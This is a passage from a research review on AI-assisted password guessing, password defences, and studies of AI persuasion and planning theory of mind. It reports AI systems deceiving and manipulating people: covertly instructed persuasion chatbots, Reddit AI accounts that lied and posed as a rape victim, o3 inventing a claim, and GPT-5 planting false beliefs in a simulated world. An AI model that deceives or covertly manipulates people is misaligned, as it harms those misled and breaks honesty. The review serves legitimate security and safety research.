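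The PassGPT+ study comes closer to testing whether ordinary text helps. Anand and colleagues took GPT-2, an early language model, and trained it further on leaked passwords. Within 100 million guesses, the resulting model guessed 22.53% of the test passwords, compared with 19.37% for PassGPT, which has a similar design but was trained only on passwords. However, the new model was also larger and was trained on the password data three times instead of once. The researchers didn't test the effects of these differences separately, so the improvement may have little to do with ordinary text.

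In *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, Zou, An and Wang (2025) report beating the best earlier method by 13.44% to 36.14%. This is good evidence that large language models can become strong guessers, but weaker evidence that knowing language is the reason, because a large model may also be better at learning from passwords.

Language models might help an attacker more by collecting side information than by guessing passwords from it. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that they could gather facts about a victim from social media without supervision, and that developers could train them to guess passwords directly from those facts. Personal-PCFG already made good use of such facts in 2016, but someone had to supply them. If collecting them took almost no human effort, attackers could target people who are not worth an hour of anyone's time today. The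 paper argues for this but does not test it experimentally.

### Is this psychology?

These results show only in a loose sense that an attacker can replace technical skill with psychology. Password guessing needs little theory of mind, and although KNNGuess starts from one person's old password, most of what it has learned is about people in general.

Judging by the passwords it guessed, KNNGuess also seems to have relied little on understanding. Li and Wang sorted its successes into small edits to the old password, switches to a popular password, and new passwords related to the old one only in meaning, such as one that replaces a shark with a bear. Of about 35,000 guessed passwords, only 636, or less than 2%, were related in meaning. Another 6,370 were popular passwords, and most of the rest appear to be small edits.

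Reasoning about motives could even mislead an attacker. Bonneau found that Yahoo! users who had stored a payment card avoided the very weakest passwords more often than other users, but their passwords were no harder to crack from a stolen file. An attacker who expected people to choose much better passwords when money was at stake would have predicted this less well than one who simply counted passwords.

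Insight into people can still help someone design a guessing method, and may matter most when there is little data to learn from. Li and colleagues knew where to look because they reasoned that people have limited memories and would fall back on familiar facts. The people who wrote Hashcat's rules also drew on what they knew about human habits. But once millions of leaked passwords are available, a neural network can find many of the same habits without anyone describing them.

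The leaked data is a large technical input. Li and Wang used 4.8 billion passwords from 12 leaks. Once an attacker has the data, the remaining technical requirements are modest. KNNGuess ran on a single workstation and took about 16 minutes to train in one test. Anand and colleagues trained PassGPT+ in 30 hours on an ordinary gaming graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. Someone still has to write the software, but researchers often publish theirs.

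So knowing how people choose passwords does save work for an individual attacker, who can use other people's break-ins and code. The saving is much smaller if we count all the technical work that went into the attack. For the same reason, success at guessing passwords is poor evidence that an AI system understands people. A system could guess passwords very well and still be unable to predict how a particular person would respond to an unfamiliar request.

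### Defences

Limiting the number of guesses works well against attackers who rely on popular passwords. Among English-speaking Yahoo! users, lowering the limit from 1,000 guesses to ten would reduce such an attacker's success from about 8% to about 1%. The same change reduces KNNGuess's success against common users only from 51% to 43%, because it tries its best guess first. When exact reuse is excluded, the lower limit helps more, especially for security-savvy users, whose risk falls from 15.89% to 5.91%.

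Many websites also allow far more attempts than NIST's limit of 100 in 30 days. Li and Wang report that ten of the most popular sites allow between 120 and 1,440 a day. Looser limits have good reasons behind them, since people forget their passwords and a strict limit lets a stranger lock them out on purpose.

Limiting login attempts doesn't protect a stolen password file. Sites can slow an attack on the file by scrambling each password many times, so that every guess takes more computation. Bonneau concludes that no practical amount of scrambling will stop an attacker from breaking into many accounts, because so many people choose very common passwords.

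Blocklists address that problem by refusing the most popular passwords. This removes the best guesses of an attacker who has only a population model, although some users will just move to the next most obvious choice. Blocklists do much less against an attacker who knows personal facts, since a birthday that is a terrible choice for one person may not be common enough to be blocked. For bank cards, banning weak PINs lowers a thief's estimated odds from one wallet in 11 to one in 18, which is still a decent chance.

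A site could instead warn users that a password is weak for them in particular. Li and Wang, Li and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues all propose password meters that do this. I doubt that warnings alone will achieve much. When Yahoo! introduced a six-character minimum and a graphical strength meter, security against online guessing hardly changed, and resistance to an attack on a stolen file rose by only about one bit. Yahoo!'s meter was simpler than the proposed ones, but it also relied on people making better choices when told to.

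If a password manager generates a separate random password for every site, the user no longer chooses those passwords. P(x | s) then equals P(x), and neither an old password nor a birthday helps an attacker guess another one. The user still has to choose the manager's master password, which Li and colleagues point out is still vulnerable to guesses based on personal facts.

In its current guidelines, revised in 2025, NIST tells services to check new passwords against a blocklist, accept password managers, and require at least 15 characters when a password is the only safeguard. It also tells them to stop requiring a mixture of character types, forcing scheduled password changes, and using security questions. The old rules on mixtures and regular changes encouraged the small, predictable edits that KNNGuess is good at guessing.

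Passkeys go further and replace the password. The user's device randomly generates a pair of cryptographic keys and uses one of them to prove the user's identity to the website. Because no person chooses the keys, knowing the target's birthday, habits and old passwords doesn't help a guesser at the login page. A passkey, like Cloudflare's security keys, also won't work on a fake site.

Knowing how people choose passwords may still help against accounts that use passkeys, because many services that accept passkeys also keep a password as a backup. People who lose their devices also need some way to get back in. If they can do this by calling a help desk, an attacker has to convince the person who answers instead of guessing the owner's password.

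## Does tailoring an argument to its target make AI more persuasive?

An attacker who has to convince a help-desk worker can tailor the message to the worker's traits or beliefs. Most experiments on whether tailoring makes AI more persuasive measure opinions on public policy, not security decisions. They generally find that a tailored argument does little better than a good generic one, although one well-known experiment found a substantial gain.

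### What GPT-4 did with six facts

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 900 people in the United States for ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another participant or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these facts to choose more convincing arguments. They sorted 30 topics into three groups by how strongly people felt about them. The study had 12 conditions, one for each combination of opponent type, access to the facts and topic group, with 50 debates in each.

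Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 1 to 5, argued for a randomly chosen side, and then rated the statement again. People who debated GPT-4 when it had the six facts had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent than people who debated a human who didn't have the facts. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For example, if 40% of the people who debated a human reached some level of agreement with their opponent, the odds would be 40 to 60, or 0.67. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 1.21, which corresponds to about 55% of people.

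The paper also expresses this result as GPT-4 being more persuasive "64.4% of the time". If each person who debated GPT-4 were paired with someone who started from the same view but debated a human, some pairs would end up agreeing with their opponents equally. In 64.4% of the other pairs, the person who debated GPT-4 would be the one who agreed more. The figure is easy to misread as the share of people whose minds GPT-4 changed.

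The estimate is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 26.0% to 160.7% higher odds. In the example above, the share of people reaching that level of agreement could be between 46% and 63%.

The 81.2% increase in odds compares GPT-4, given facts about its opponent, with a human, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 had without those facts. GPT-4 without the facts had 21.9% higher odds than a human, although that difference could easily be chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 suggests that the facts themselves raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. The P-value for this comparison is 0.04, meaning that if the facts made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in 25. That implies a confidence interval from almost no gain to more than double the odds.

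Other researchers have repeated the larger figure, 81.2%, as though it were the gain from tailoring. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as evidence of a "consensus" that personalization is decisive. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), Timm, Talele and Haimes write that models were about 80% more persuasive when they had their opponent's demographics.

Human debaters were not measurably more persuasive when given the same six facts, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to use them. On the topics people felt most strongly about, the result for GPT-4 with the facts was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. The reason the facts helped GPT-4 is also unclear. Its writing style hardly changed when it had them, and Salvi and colleagues suspect it chose different issues to raise.

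### Larger studies find smaller gains

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four policy issues. Some participants read a generic message, others read one tailored to their own political and demographic attributes, and others read one tailored to incorrect attributes. Compared with a control group, the generic messages moved opinion by 6.20 percentage points, the correctly tailored ones by 4.83 and the incorrectly tailored ones by 3.12.

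The difference between the generic and tailored messages could be chance, but there is no sign that tailoring helped overall. On sanctions against China, the tailored messages clearly did worse than the generic ones, scoring 7.29 points compared with 11.94. Giving GPT-4 nine facts about a person worked no better than giving it one.

The researchers suggest that the best argument for a policy may depend little on who is listening. GPT-4's information about what particular groups believe may also have been inaccurate, or its messages may have reduced each group to a stereotype that put its members off. Two psychologists, Teeny and Matz, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can't personalize persuasion. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed, noting in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

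*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from two experiments, one on immigration (1,862 people) and one on education (1,819 people). GPT-4's messages moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points on average, and the tailored ones were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of two points, but not necessarily a smaller one.

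The most precise estimate comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 people in the UK talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. To personalize the conversations, the researchers gave the model the participant's initial opinion and written explanation of it, trained the model on personal data, or had a second model use such data to pick the most promising reply. Across these methods, personalization increased persuasion by 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the 9.4-point average effect of a conversation.

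The study also measured several other ways to make a model more persuasive.

| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalizing the argument | 0.43 |
| Using ten times more computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive reply (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
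| Replacing an August 2024 version of GPT-4o with a March 2025 version | 3.50 |

The table somewhat overstates the gap between personalization and the other methods. For commercial models, using a second model to pick replies added only 0.63 points, and the benefit of more computing power was also unclear. But no method of personalization added more than one point in any of the studies, while telling a model to use facts and evidence added more than two.

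That instruction doesn't require knowing the target, because it relies on a population model, the prediction that people in general find facts and evidence convincing. The same study tested prompts based on other ideas from psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, and some of them were less persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade.

### Matching advertisements to personality

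Researchers were testing tailored persuasion well before chatbots could debate. In 2017, Matz and others published a field experiment on Facebook with more than 3.5 million people. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* describes how they predicted users' personalities and showed them matching advertisements, which changed what people bought. The experiment focused on extraversion and openness to experience.

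Experiments run through an advertising platform have a serious weakness, because the platform's software decides which members of an audience see each advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond. People who see an advertisement matched to them may therefore differ from people who see a mismatched one in ways that also affect whether they buy. This makes it hard to know how much of a difference in sales comes from the matching.

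Online experiments can avoid this problem by assigning advertisements at random, but they often don't measure whether people change their minds. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) tested personality-matched political advertisements in four studies in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*. A survey of the field, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), reports that such matching produced small but measurable gains in how persuasive people thought the advertisements were. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found in three further studies that warning people about the targeting did not remove the advantage, in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*.

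People can rate a message highly without acting on it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a chatbot's personality or emotional language affected how much people trusted it, but had no consistent effect on whether they gave to charity. The advertising studies are decent evidence that people like messages that suit them, but weaker evidence that an attacker could use such messages to change someone's decision.

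### Why the studies disagree

How much tailoring seems to help depends heavily on what researchers compare the tailored message with. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, tailoring appears to add 1.71 points compared with a wrongly tailored message, but to lose 1.37 points compared with a generic one. Neither difference is statistically clear, but a study that compared tailored messages only with wrongly tailored ones could easily make tailoring look useful when it wasn't. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found the same kind of problem with AI-written donation appeals. Wrongly tailored appeals did worse than generic ones in both studies, while correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones in only one.

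Tailoring can also backfire when the persuader misjudges what will appeal to people. This probably explains why GPT-4's tailored messages on China did worse than its generic ones.

Tappin and colleagues' advertising experiment supports this explanation. Targeting helped there, and it relied on people's measured responses to each advertisement, while GPT-4 had to guess from a short list of attributes. But better data can't be the whole answer. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on tens of thousands of persuasive conversations to pick personalized replies, and that also added less than one point. On many political issues, people may not differ much in which arguments convince them.

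Researchers also mean different things by tailoring. Argyle and colleagues summarized each message's main argument and found that the tailored and generic arguments largely overlapped, although the wording was different. If the benefit comes from choosing a different argument, as Salvi and colleagues suspect, an experiment that mostly changes the wording would miss it.

The benefit of tailoring is also harder to detect in a conversation, because someone who explains why they oppose a policy gives even a "generic" chatbot information it can use in its next reply. Experiments that give a profile to only one of two chatbots therefore measure the value of knowing about someone in advance rather than the value of adapting to them.

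Finally, Salvi and colleagues had only 150 people in each group that debated GPT-4. In a study that small, a gain reaches statistical significance only if it looks large, so significant gains tend to be overestimates. Nearly all these results are compatible with a small benefit from tailoring, which is more likely than the 49% increase in odds that the figures from Salvi and colleagues suggest.

There is still fairly little evidence on tailoring by language models. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalization. Timm and colleagues' experiment had 33 participants. Its most successful method changed people's positions 51% of the time, compared with 32% for a written human argument. But that method combined personal data with invented statistics and a live debate, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of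 the personal data.

### Saying more instead of knowing more

AI can be very persuasive without a profile of its listener. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with canvassers and champion debaters in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the revised version of their study. They report that AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

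To try to close the gap, the researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations. The debaters used more facts afterwards, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. The debaters and the AI tied only when the AI was limited to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. Its normal replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

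The limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, whether or not the claims were accurate. This is strong evidence that the number of claims matters, but the limits had other effects too. People felt less understood by the slower AI and enjoyed the conversation less.

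Human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. The AI's advantage over humans also appeared in nearly all the groups the researchers examined, with clear results in 45 of 49. This suggests that a fact-heavy approach works on a wide range of people, so tailoring has less to add.

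Hackenburg and colleagues don't know why making more claims works. Each claim might persuade people a little more, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Or a persuader who makes many claims might be more likely to hit on one that appeals to the listener. If so, an AI that can make 37 claims in a long conversation may not need to know which one will work, just as an attacker who can try every date of the year doesn't need to know the target's birthday.

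On this account, tailoring should help most when the persuader has room for only a few arguments. That fits Salvi and colleagues' result, because they told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. But tailoring didn't make Hackenburg and Margetts' 200-word messages more persuasive, which fits less well because those messages were also short. None of these experiments varied both the length of the argument and the facts about the listener, so the idea remains untested.

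### Do the effects last outside the laboratory?

Most of a conversation's effect fades within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. A short-lived effect may still be enough for an attacker who needs someone to approve a request today, but is much less useful for changing what a population believes.

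The experiments also pay people to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people mostly choose their own topics. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups.

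One group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against each user's existing view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used a normal chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, each person in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers normally vary), or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 0.49 points. In a vote among participants on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert chatbot would have changed the result by an estimated one percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation by an estimated 21 points.

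The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade people. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Of the people assigned to it, 40% never encountered the subject, although the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site after five weeks, when only a third of the group had encountered basic income.

But low exposure explains only part of the gap. The estimated effect on people who received the covert argument was 0.068 standard deviations, twice the overall figure but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Some of the remaining difference may be because the effect faded before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect of receiving it was 0.14, although this comparison is less reliable because the researchers didn't assign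 those openings at random.

The covert arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. A brief aside in a conversation about something else is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. In a separate test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions to present social media favourably. This moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, so the chatbot could persuade people covertly when they were paying attention to the subject.

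Even with the restrained version, participants who used the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to think that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to make covert persuasion both effective and hard to notice.

The researchers chose an issue on which few people have firm views and paid participants to use the chatbot, which should have made persuasion easier. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study. The experiment also didn't compare tailored with generic arguments, so it is better evidence about reaching people than about whether knowing them helps to persuade them.

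### How to read the gap

These results fit fairly well with Tadepalli's explanation that experiments make persuasion easy because participants have agreed to pay attention. Simon also thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that a campaign would spend $48 to $75 per voter persuaded by AI, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 using traditional methods. This saving is useful, but much smaller than one might expect from AI's success in laboratory conversations.

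Linch, writing for Forethought before the field experiment came out, also gave more weight to real-world effects. But Linch thinks experiments may understate what AI can do, because ethical rules stop researchers from testing the most manipulative methods.

Linch's main example is a covert study by researchers in Zurich, who used GPT-4o to post comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The AI accounts did better than about 98% of real users at changing minds. In OpenAI's test, which used similar arguments but asked contractors to rate them, GPT-4o ranked at only about the 78th percentile. The AI accounts also lied, including by pretending to be a rape victim. Linch considers the study unethical but thinks the lying made it more realistic, because someone using AI to cause serious harm would probably lie too.

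The Reddit result is compatible with the field experiment. People on that forum have asked for an argument and are likely to read it, so the AI didn't have to win their attention. The important difference seems to be whether the target is already engaged, not whether the persuasion happens in a laboratory.

The small average effect is also not too reassuring because an attacker may need only one susceptible person, whereas a campaign has to move many voters. The 0.034 average could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that about one person in 30 moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else moved. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* cites a large field experiment on social media campaigns that found no average effect but found effects in particular subgroups.

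An attacker who can try many people can also succeed without tailoring, because small chances add up. If the same message had a 1% chance of working on each employee, independently of the others, sending it to 300 employees would give about a 95% chance of at least one success.

The argument is weaker than the arithmetic makes it look. Each failed attempt gives someone a chance to report the attacker, and employees who have had the same training are likely to reject the same message. A shift in someone's opinion about basic income is also weak evidence of whether they would hand over a password. If only one person can approve a request, the attacker can't move on to someone more susceptible.

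## Do persuasive AI models work out what their targets think?

AI models can persuade people without a profile of them, but they might still work out what each person thinks during the conversation. In the most direct test so far, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, planned well when researchers told it what its target thought and very badly when it had to find this out itself. It was persuasive with human targets in both cases.

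### How researchers usually test theory of mind

The standard test is a short story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, someone moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back? Answering "in the basket" seems to require keeping Sally's false belief separate from the marble's true location.

Language models often do well on stories like this. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) cites studies in which models such as GPT-4 performed about as well as children aged seven to ten, or as well as adults on some tasks, such as detecting irony. In one study, models outperformed people on questions about six nested mental states (what Anne thinks Beth thinks Charles wants, and so on).

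But a right answer doesn't require reasoning about Sally's beliefs, because the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" gives the same answer. The story, or hundreds like it, may also have been in a language model's training data. Changing a detail is one way to check. If the box is made of glass, Sally can see the marble as soon as she walks in, and a model that still answers "in the basket" is probably repeating the familiar ending. Nguyen reports that simple changes to the stories led models to wrong answers, and that most models did worse than people on several benchmarks designed to be hard for them. Those studies date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may fail much less often.

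Some evidence also suggests that models do more than repeat familiar endings. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's internal activity. According to Nguyen, two research groups used probes to recover what the characters in a story believed, and altering the activity that the probes had identified changed how well the models answered questions about those beliefs. Memorized endings wouldn't easily explain this, so at least some models seem to keep track of characters' beliefs and use them.

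### Predicting a mind and changing one

A model could get a perfect score on these stories and still lack much of what an attacker needs. Predicting that a colleague will open the old version of a file is different from working out what to tell them so that they open the new one. To work that out, you have to compare the likely effects of several things you could say. If you don't know what the colleague has already heard, you also have to realise that you should ask. Planning theory of mind is the ability to use what someone believes and wants to choose actions that change what they believe or do.

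*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of understanding that a persuader might have. A persuader with associative understanding has learned which cues go with which behaviour, for example that people who mention their children often respond to arguments about safety. Causal understanding means treating beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour, which lets the persuader reason about what would happen if one belief changed. Moore and colleagues use the term "planning theory of mind" only for causal understanding.

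Ordinary persuasion experiments can't show whether a model works out what its target thinks, because a model can persuade people with a stock argument or a striking statistic. Some researchers have built tests from real negotiations, but in these the model only reads a finished dialogue and predicts how the people in it behave, without having to decide what to say.

### A game in which saying everything loses

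Moore and colleagues used a game called MindGames to get around these problems. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals on a subject such as AI policy or school lunches. Each proposal increases, decreases or has no effect on each of three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, while the target doesn't know four of them and has its own likes and dislikes.

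In one game, the persuader wants proposal A and the target starts out preferring C. The target likes safety, fast development and public trust. If the persuader says only that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, the target switches to A. But if the persuader adds that B speeds up development and increases trust, the target chooses B. The researchers built every game so that the persuader succeeds by stating two particular facts, but fails by saying nothing or saying everything.

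The persuader can see what the target knows and values in the "revealed" version, but has to ask or work it out in the "hidden" version.

Guessing rarely works. Of the nine facts, two are needed, two spoil the result and five make no difference. If a persuader states n facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first part is the chance of avoiding both spoilers, and the part in brackets is the chance of then including both needed facts. Their product is highest, at about 7.5%, when the persuader reveals six facts. A persuader who reveals fewer usually misses a needed fact, and one who reveals more usually includes a spoiler.

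Moore and colleagues ran the game with three kinds of target. The first was a bot that always chose the proposal best suited to its values, given the facts it knew. It answered truthfully when asked what it knew or liked, believed every fact it heard, volunteered nothing and ignored everything else, including eloquence. The second was a person playing a role with assigned values, who earned a $1 bonus for choosing the best proposal. The third was a person with their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

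| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |

### Against the bot

When o3 could see what the bot knew and valued, it won almost three times as often as the human persuaders, but it did no better than chance when it couldn't. The humans did moderately well on average in both versions, though some never won a game and others won every one they played.

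Asking fewer questions explains only part of o3's failure. In hidden games it asked an average of 4.7, compared with 6.1 for the humans. It differed more in the number of facts it stated, 5.3 per game compared with the humans' 2.5. A persuader can't take a fact back once the target has learned it, so stating facts before asking questions is a bad strategy in this game.

In one transcript, for example, o3 opened by praising a proposal for speeding up AI development and increasing public trust. It didn't ask how the target felt about either until its fourth message, and the target disliked both. o3 then claimed that the proposal's effect on safety was a "10-point swing", although the game describes effects only as increases, decreases or no change. The claim might have impressed a person, but it had no effect on the target, which was a bot.

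### Why people were easier to persuade

o3's success rate in hidden games rose from 6% to 51% when the targets were humans with assigned values. It did this while asking less than one question every two games and stating more than four facts in each. It outperformed the human persuaders in every comparison with a human target, but its leads were statistically clear only in the revealed games. Its leads in the hidden games, 51% to 34% and 43% to 37%, could be due to chance.

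The 94% figure needs particular care because it comes from only 18 games, of which o3 won 17. Moore and colleagues left out every game in which the target's first choice didn't fit the target's values. In the experiment with people's own values, that removed about three-quarters of o3's completed games and about half of the human persuaders', leaving small samples. The persuader can't have caused the mismatches, because the targets made these choices before the conversation began. o3 still leads in the revealed games when the researchers put the excluded games back.

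To find out why people were easier to persuade, the researchers calculated what the bot would have chosen if it had learned the same facts. In the hidden games with assigned values, o3 persuaded the real targets 51% of the time, and the human persuaders did so 34% of the time. The messages from each would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. Nearly all their success in these games therefore came from something other than choosing the right facts for the target.

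Some of it probably came from cooperation. People volunteered what they cared about and asked about things they didn't know, so the persuader had less need to ask. When two proposals looked equally good, a person might also go along with what the other player wanted, while the bot always kept its original choice.

In the assigned-values experiment, people made the same choice as the bot would have in 61% of games, a different but equally good one in 20%, and a better one in 19%. They almost never made a worse one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that o3 can get people to choose what it wants when they lose nothing by it, but poor evidence that it can fool them into acting against their own interests.

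When people used their own values, a persuader could also try to change what they cared about. In that experiment, o3 won 66% of the revealed and hidden games combined, but its messages would have worked on the bot in only 12% of games. The large number of facts o3 stated may have helped too, as it seems to have done in the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied.

These results separate persuasion from planning theory of mind fairly well. If o3 had needed to work out what its targets thought, it should have done badly with people too, or at least asked them more questions than it asked the bot. It did neither. An AI model's success at persuading someone is therefore weak evidence that it understands them. The same is true of the human persuaders, who asked far fewer questions when their targets were people.

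It is less clear how the results apply to an overseer. Human targets in the game were told that they should listen to the other player to help them choose, while an overseer's job is to be suspicious. Moore and colleagues expect that humans may be better than o3 at persuading people who think carefully about what they hear, but haven't tested this. The bot isn't a realistic overseer either, because although it is hard to persuade, it discloses its exact information and preferences to anyone who asks.

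### Unable to ask, or not inclined to?

Moore and colleagues' explanation is that o3 relies on associations and has no causal model of other minds. They acknowledge that it might instead struggle to plan over many steps or keep track of information, or might expect a more cooperative partner. Their earlier study suggests that, for at least one model, much of the problem was that it didn't ask.

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested o1-preview, one of o3's predecessors, against the same kind of bot. It won 78% of revealed games but only about 18% of hidden games, where human persuaders won 29%. In its first message it stated about 2.3 facts on average, compared with about 0.5 for people.

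The researchers then changed the hidden game in several ways to encourage the model to ask questions. A hint to ask about the target's preferences didn't help much. Showing the model an example of a successful game raised its success rate from about 20% to 60%. Making it choose on every turn between asking a question and stating a fact raised the rate to 80%, about as high as when it was told from the start what the target thought.

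Each of these versions had only 20 games, so a measured rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%, but even 58% is far above 20%. It seems that o1-preview could use the answers to its questions well but rarely asked the right ones unless something prompted it to. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, improved only when it had to choose between asking and stating. Non-reasoning models asked more questions in the modified games but didn't win more often.

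The researchers argue that knowing what to ask is an essential part of theory of mind, because it shows that the persuader realises the target may know and want different things. That view is reasonable, but it gives defenders little reassurance, because an attacker using an AI model can supply the structure that the model lacks. The 80% result suggests that this structure can be very simple.

### GPT-5 and planted beliefs

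The strongest evidence that newer models can plan around what others think comes from an experiment without any conversation. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the Sally story by giving a model a belief to create instead of asking it what a character believes. In a small simulated world, the model could move people and objects between rooms, put objects into containers or take them out, and change an object's state, such as the temperature of a minibar.

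Suppose the goal is for Liam to falsely believe that Ava is in the break room. The model could bring both of them into the break room, send Liam out, and then move Ava somewhere else. Some goals involved beliefs about beliefs, such as what Liam believes Ava believes, and some combined two or three beliefs that all had to hold at the end. The researchers set each of 120 goals in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception, for a total of 600 tasks.

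GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human group. That group was 40 people recruited online who had first passed two easy versions of the task. The comparison isn't exact because they used a click-and-drag display. People with more expertise or a stronger reason to succeed might also have done better.

For every task, the researchers also wrote a conventional version, in which the model read a story that achieved the same goal and answered questions about what each character believed. This allows a comparison between acting and answering questions. The table gives success rates for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

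| Model | Created the beliefs | Answered all the matching questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7% |

The top four models scored within about seven points of each other at answering questions, but ranged from 34% to 80% at creating beliefs. Their order on the questions was the reverse of their order at creating beliefs, although some of the differences were tiny. Question scores alone would therefore not have identified which of these models was best at planting a false belief. GPT-5 also created the beliefs in 74 of the 102 tasks whose questions it got wrong.

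All the models, like the people, did better when the belief they had to create was true. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of the odds with a true one. False beliefs are harder to create partly because the model has to hide things from the character as well as show them. Slater and colleagues call the difference a positive signal, because it suggests that models are better at honest tasks than deceptive ones. But the difference was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model, so it may not last. The result also doesn't show whether a model would choose to deceive anyone.

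GPT-5's success also depended more on the setting than people's did. Its success rate typically varied by about five points between places such as a hotel and a military base, compared with about one point for people, even though the underlying tasks were the same. This suggests that GPT-5 may partly rely on associations between words, and the researchers don't rule out other shortcuts.

These results only partly contradict the MindGames findings. They show that a model can plan several steps ahead to give someone else a particular belief, so not all language models fail at this. But the characters in this world have no wishes, go wherever the model sends them, and learn things only by seeing them. The model always knows who has seen what and never has to ask. That makes the task more like the revealed version of MindGames, in which o3 also did well.

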